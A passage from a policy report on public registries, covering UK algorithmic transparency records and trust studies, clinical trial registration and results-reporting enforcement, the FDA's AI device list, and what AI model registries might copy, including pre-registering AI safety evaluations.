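In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. It says the work provided "insights", but it does not appear to have published them. The UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which covers that quarter, doesn't mention the evaluation. The method is also unclear. The service says it analysed published records, which could show whether they are readable and complete, but it would also have had to ask people to learn whether the records change their trust.

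The best evidence therefore comes from academic experiments on related questions. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, separated two parts of transparency: whether outsiders can access an algorithm, and whether someone explains its decision. He tested both with two invented cases, one about a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and one about suspected welfare fraud, where they have much more.

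Explaining the decision affected trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human official involved. But the results differed between the two cases, so they may not apply to other decisions, such as those about school places or parking fines. The finding is only partly encouraging for the UK records because a record, like a Dutch register entry, describes a tool in general and can't explain an individual decision.

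*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports randomised survey experiments in Finland with 842 senior public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Participants judged automated decisions in child protection, where a mistake can do great harm. Both groups saw the decisions as more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent, and also when people kept some discretion over the outcome. The effects were larger among the administrators.

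Samples of this size make the result fairly reliable, but they can also detect small effects. If researchers split 3,245 people into two equal groups and asked a yes-or-no question, a difference of about 3.5 percentage points would usually be statistically significant. The gap between administrators and citizens may matter more, because senior officials decide whether to build registries and could easily overestimate how much transparency reassures everyone else.

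### Why the experiments do not test a registry

In a survey experiment, the researcher puts the information in front of the participants. A registry leaves people to discover that an algorithm was involved, find the record and read it. Its direct effect on average trust therefore depends on how many do so:

average change in trust = share of people who read the record × change among readers

If reading a record raised trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only one in 1,000 affected people read it, average trust would rise by 0.01 points, too little for an ordinary survey to detect.

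A registry might also affect trust indirectly. Journalists could report on its records, which might raise or lower trust depending on what they find, and people might feel reassured just by knowing that records exist. The experiments don't measure either effect.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. The Department for Work and Pensions could add a link to the relevant record in a random half of its letters about advance payments, then compare the two groups' trust, understanding of the decision and rate of challenges. Researchers could also have used the mandate's phased introduction, by surveying users of the first departments' services before and after publication and comparing them with users of services that joined later.

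### Trust and accountability

Even a well-designed test of trust would not show whether the records make anyone accountable. Trust is an attitude, while accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that can question a public body and judge its answers. Trust is also useful only when the tool deserves it, so if a registry exposes a bad system, people should trust that system less.

Suppose half of the government's tools are sound and half are flawed, and people who know nothing about a tool rate their trust in it at 50 out of 100. The table gives invented results for two kinds of record.

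| What people read | Trust in sound tools | Trust in flawed tools | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Records that help them tell the tools apart | 65 | 35 | 50 |
| Records that only reassure them | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Reassuring records would score well in a survey of average trust, even though they are useless for finding flawed tools. A better evaluation would show people the records of tools that experts had already judged, and measure whether trust rose in the good tools and fell in the bad ones.

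If outsiders had been able to examine the exam algorithm before students received their grades, they might have noticed the advantage it gave private schools in time for officials to correct it. This would have reduced trust in the algorithm but left the students better off.

Governments still have good reasons to want trust. People who distrust a public service may not claim money they are entitled to. A department that publishes an embarrassing error rate and then fixes the problem might earn more trust as an institution, even while people lose faith in the tool. But Grimmelikhuijsen found that opinions of the algorithm partly affect opinions of the official, so distrust of the tool could also reduce trust in the department.

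Treating trust as the goal also affects how officials write the records. The government's guidance lists public scrutiny as a benefit, but later treats public and media attention as a risk to "mitigate" and advises public bodies to have their communications team approve the text. Press officers can make a record clearer, but they also have a reason to remove the awkward figures that journalists would most want to see.

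There is little public evidence in the UK so far of signs of accountability, such as questions about particular tools, corrected errors and withdrawn systems. Murray's answers in Parliament were about the system as a whole, and Tesseract combined the records into one dataset to study patterns across government. Dutch watchdogs, who had a similar resource, told Nieuwenhuizen they did not find it useful.

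The UK records could provide some of this evidence. When a body stops using a tool, it must mark the record "Retired", and the record stays online. But the policy doesn't require the body to give a reason, so readers can't tell whether it found a serious fault or bought a newer product.

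## Medical registries: clinical trials and AI devices

There is little evidence about what AI registries change, because most are new and nobody has run a controlled study of one. Medicine has older registries, and researchers have measured some of their effects. Designers of AI registries already borrow from medicine. McKernon and colleagues, for example, based their rule for grouping versions of a model on American drug regulation. But evidence from clinical trial registries applies to AI only by analogy, because a trial is an experiment that ends, while an AI model is a product that people go on using. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices provides direct evidence, because it is a registry of AI.

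### Declaring the outcome in advance

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, usually by comparing people who receive it with people who don't. Researchers measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If they choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the results, they can make a useless treatment look effective.

By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. If the researchers measure *n* unrelated outcomes, then:

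chance of at least one apparent benefit = 1 − 0.975^*n*

With 20 outcomes, the chance is about 40%. Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but it usually stays well above 2.5%.

Registration takes away this choice because researchers enter the trial's design and main, or "primary", outcome in a public registry before the trial starts. The largest registry is the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, which keeps earlier versions of each entry. If the entry named heart attacks as the primary outcome and the published paper emphasises blood pressure, any reader can see the switch.

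A registry also reveals trials whose results never appear. In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, *Beyond Trial Registration*, 2005).

Congress created ClinicalTrials.gov through a 1997 law. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* describes the two later rules that did most to make researchers use it. Since 2005, the journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have refused to publish a trial unless its researchers registered it before enrolling participants. A 2007 law then required many trials to post their results in the registry, normally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome.

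The journals can enforce registration because researchers need to publish, and an editor can check a registration number in a minute without proving wrongdoing. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the 2007 law does not apply to most of them. The journals' rule is probably a large part of why those studies were registered, though some funders and other countries also require registration.

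However, journals still publish some trials that were not registered in advance. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 698 of them in advance and published articles about 750, so at least 52 were published without advance registration. The committee's rule applies only to its member journals, and an author rejected by one journal can try another.

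### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known measurement of what registration changed. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year. Before publishing their results, researchers had registered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 and all 25 published from 2000 onwards.

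Seventeen of the earlier trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the later ones (8%). Yet 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the later trials, roughly the same share as before 2000.

This before-and-after comparison suggests that registration may have caused the fall, but it can't prove it, because other things changed around 2000 too. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some of them. Comparing a new drug with an existing one makes a benefit harder to show, but the later trials were no more likely to do this. Ordinary heart care, however, had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in designing trials. Kaplan and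 Irvin say their study does not allow causal conclusions.

The outcomes that the trials measured also changed. About half of the earlier trials measured an intermediate outcome, such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can improve more easily than it can prevent deaths. Sorting the trials by the primary outcomes listed in the paper gives a rough idea of how much this matters.

| Primary outcome | Found a benefit, published before 2000 | Found a benefit, published from 2000 |
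|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Intermediate measures | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The fall is just as steep among trials that counted deaths and other events, so the change of outcomes doesn't explain it.

A bigger difficulty is that researchers must have registered at least 12 of the 25 later trials partway through, since those trials were first funded before the 1997 law created the registry. Registering midway still helps if nobody has seen the results, but less than registering at the start. The study also divides earlier from later trials at a date five years before the journals' rule and seven years before the law on results, so it doesn't measure the effect of either. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but nobody can tell how much from 55 trials.

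### Late results and the missing fines

The law on reporting results is easier to evaluate because it sets a deadline. The government took almost ten years to write the detailed rules, and the first trials under them had to report in January 2018. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole registry and used each entry's fields to work out which trials were due to report.

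The study found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (41%) on time and another 964 late. The other 1,523 had no results. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had. US government trials had the worst record, with 31% reported on time.

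The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by then, but they found no record of any fine. When they asked, the FDA replied that its goal was voluntary compliance.

Reporting may have improved a little since the 2019 study. In 2026 the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covers, compared with 36% in that study. The two figures cover slightly different kinds of trial, so the real change could be smaller. On 30 March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

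The case of Duchesnay, a Canadian company that tested a nausea drug on pregnant adolescents, shows how slowly the process moves. The company entered results in the registry's system as late as June 2022 but never completed the submission. On 17 March 2026 the FDA sent a preliminary letter giving it 30 days to respond. The next step is a formal notice, and daily fines can begin only if the company ignores it for another 30 days. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the notice followed in October, seven months after the letter.

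In July 2026 the FDA's public table, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, listed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. The maximum fine has risen with inflation to $14,724 a day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of academic research centres. A year's delay could therefore bring a fine of about $5.4 million, nearly 15 times what New York will charge an AI developer for staying unregistered for a year. The threat of a large fine has not been enough to make sponsors report on time.

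The notices seem to work. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, reports that the notices have been highly successful in getting results posted, and six of the eight entries in the FDA's table list a later response letter. But eight notices are few compared with the more than 3,000 trials covered by the agency's March reminders alone. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, has also sent over 300 letters since a critical audit in 2022. It can refuse new grants to researchers who haven't reported results, which makes it a second gatekeeper.

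Outsiders do much of the checking on whether clinical trials report their results. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, called for audits and for holding individuals accountable. His group at Oxford, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, now runs *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that identifies each overdue trial and ranks the sponsors. It gives patients and reporters this information because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. It is unclear whether publicity changes behaviour without penalties, since the share of trials reported on time stopped rising in 2018, when the site was already running.

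A registry that depends on its users' own entries is also easier to evade. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research finding that some researchers deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing" so that no results would fall due. The 2007 law partly addresses this by holding sponsors responsible for their entries. If an entry shows that a trial's results are overdue, the sponsor can't use the excuse that the entry was out of date.

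### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA's device list contained 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). None of them used generative AI. Each entry gives the product's name, its maker and a submission number, which leads to the public record of the FDA's decision.

The FDA is a stronger gatekeeper than medical journals, because a company generally can't sell a device that needs the FDA's authorisation without getting it. But the FDA's list of AI devices is only an index to those decisions. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, the agency finds AI devices by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns readers that the list is not comprehensive. A device could be missing because its summary never mentions AI. The list can also fall behind.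 Lenz (2025) noted in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that the FDA had not updated it between September 2024 and July 2025, although the individual records were still available in other databases.

Much of the AI in hospitals isn't a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only some health care applications, so a program that handles a hospital's bills, for example, would normally have no registry entry.

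Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, used the list to check how much evidence supports the devices. The study searched for trials and articles matching every device authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or returns to hospital.

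Companies may have tested the other devices in ways these figures don't capture. A maker can test X-ray-reading software on stored images without registering a trial, and a search can miss a trial whose entry doesn't name the device. The FDA also authorises many devices because they resemble one already on the market, so a company often doesn't need to run a new trial. But a doctor who wants to know whether a device helps patients will rarely find the answer in the public record.

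The record also contains little information about the people in the tests. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined the public summaries of 168 devices from 2024. Of these summaries, 43.5% included the sex of the test patients and 15.5% included their race or ethnicity.

Even a summary that gives those numbers may not show whether the device works equally well for everyone. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) reviewed 545 published studies of commercial AI for radiology. Researchers gave the number of patients by age, sex or race in 392 of them, but reported how the software performed for any such group in only 83. Some groups were probably too small for a reliable figure, but many researchers must have left out a comparison they had the data to make.

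Japan's public records have the same gap. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no approved product reported its performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three reported differences between makes of scanner. One program for finding lung nodules detected 65% of them on GE machines and 69% on Canon's.

So a regulator with the power to keep a product off the market can still leave the public with little information. Companies supply what the regulator requires, and the FDA has not required them to publish results for each group.

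### What AI registries could copy

DeVito and colleagues could identify every overdue trial because the entries are public and include the dates that determine when results are due. Few AI registries allow this. New York will publish a list of companies but not their models, and China publishes only successful filings. McKernon and colleagues want developers to confirm their entries every six months. Publishing the date of each developer's last update would be a small change, and it would let anyone list the developers who had missed a deadline.

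The rule that holds sponsors to their own entries would also be useful for AI, because it would stop a developer from excusing a missed duty by saying that it had registered the wrong compute figure.

The gatekeepers that enforce trial registration are harder to copy for AI. A medical journal loses little by refusing an unregistered trial because it has plenty of other papers to print, but a cloud provider that turned away a frontier developer could lose billions of dollars. The proposed duty on businesses to use only registered models would make buyers the gatekeepers, but a buyer who wants the best model has more reason than an editor to overlook a missing registration. Public funders are better placed to enforce registration because they lose nothing by refusing money. Britain already asks government teams to promise a transparency record before it funds their tools.

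Experience in medicine also suggests that a gatekeeper can enforce only the step it controls. Journals could require researchers to register a trial before it began, but the results came later, and the FDA had to press researchers to report them. An AI registry that checks developers only when they launch a model would probably have the same trouble getting them to report what happens afterwards.

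### Where the comparison fails

A clinical trial has a fixed protocol, which sets out one main question, a group of patients and an end date. Once the results are in the registry, the entry is essentially complete. AI developers, by contrast, keep changing their models, and the same model may write software for one customer and answer medical questions for another, so no single outcome declared in advance could cover every version and use.

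The FDA has a partial solution for devices that change. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Only 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 had one. These plans suit software with one job, such as finding lung nodules, better than they suit a general chatbot. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

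A clinical trial is more like a single safety test than a whole AI model. Before testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a developer could register the questions, the tools the model may use, the number of runs and the score that would count as dangerous. It could keep the questions confidential by filing them only with the regulator. If the developer then ran the test ten times and reported only the lowest score, it would leave a trace. None of the AI registries in China, the EU or the United States appears to require this kind of registration.

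Registering AI tests would work less well than registering clinical trials, because an AI developer could privately run the whole test in an afternoon, see the score and only then register it. A drug company can't secretly recruit several thousand heart patients before registering a trial. To detect or prevent private test runs, an inspector would need the developer's usage logs, or the regulator would have to run the test itself with questions the developer had never seen.
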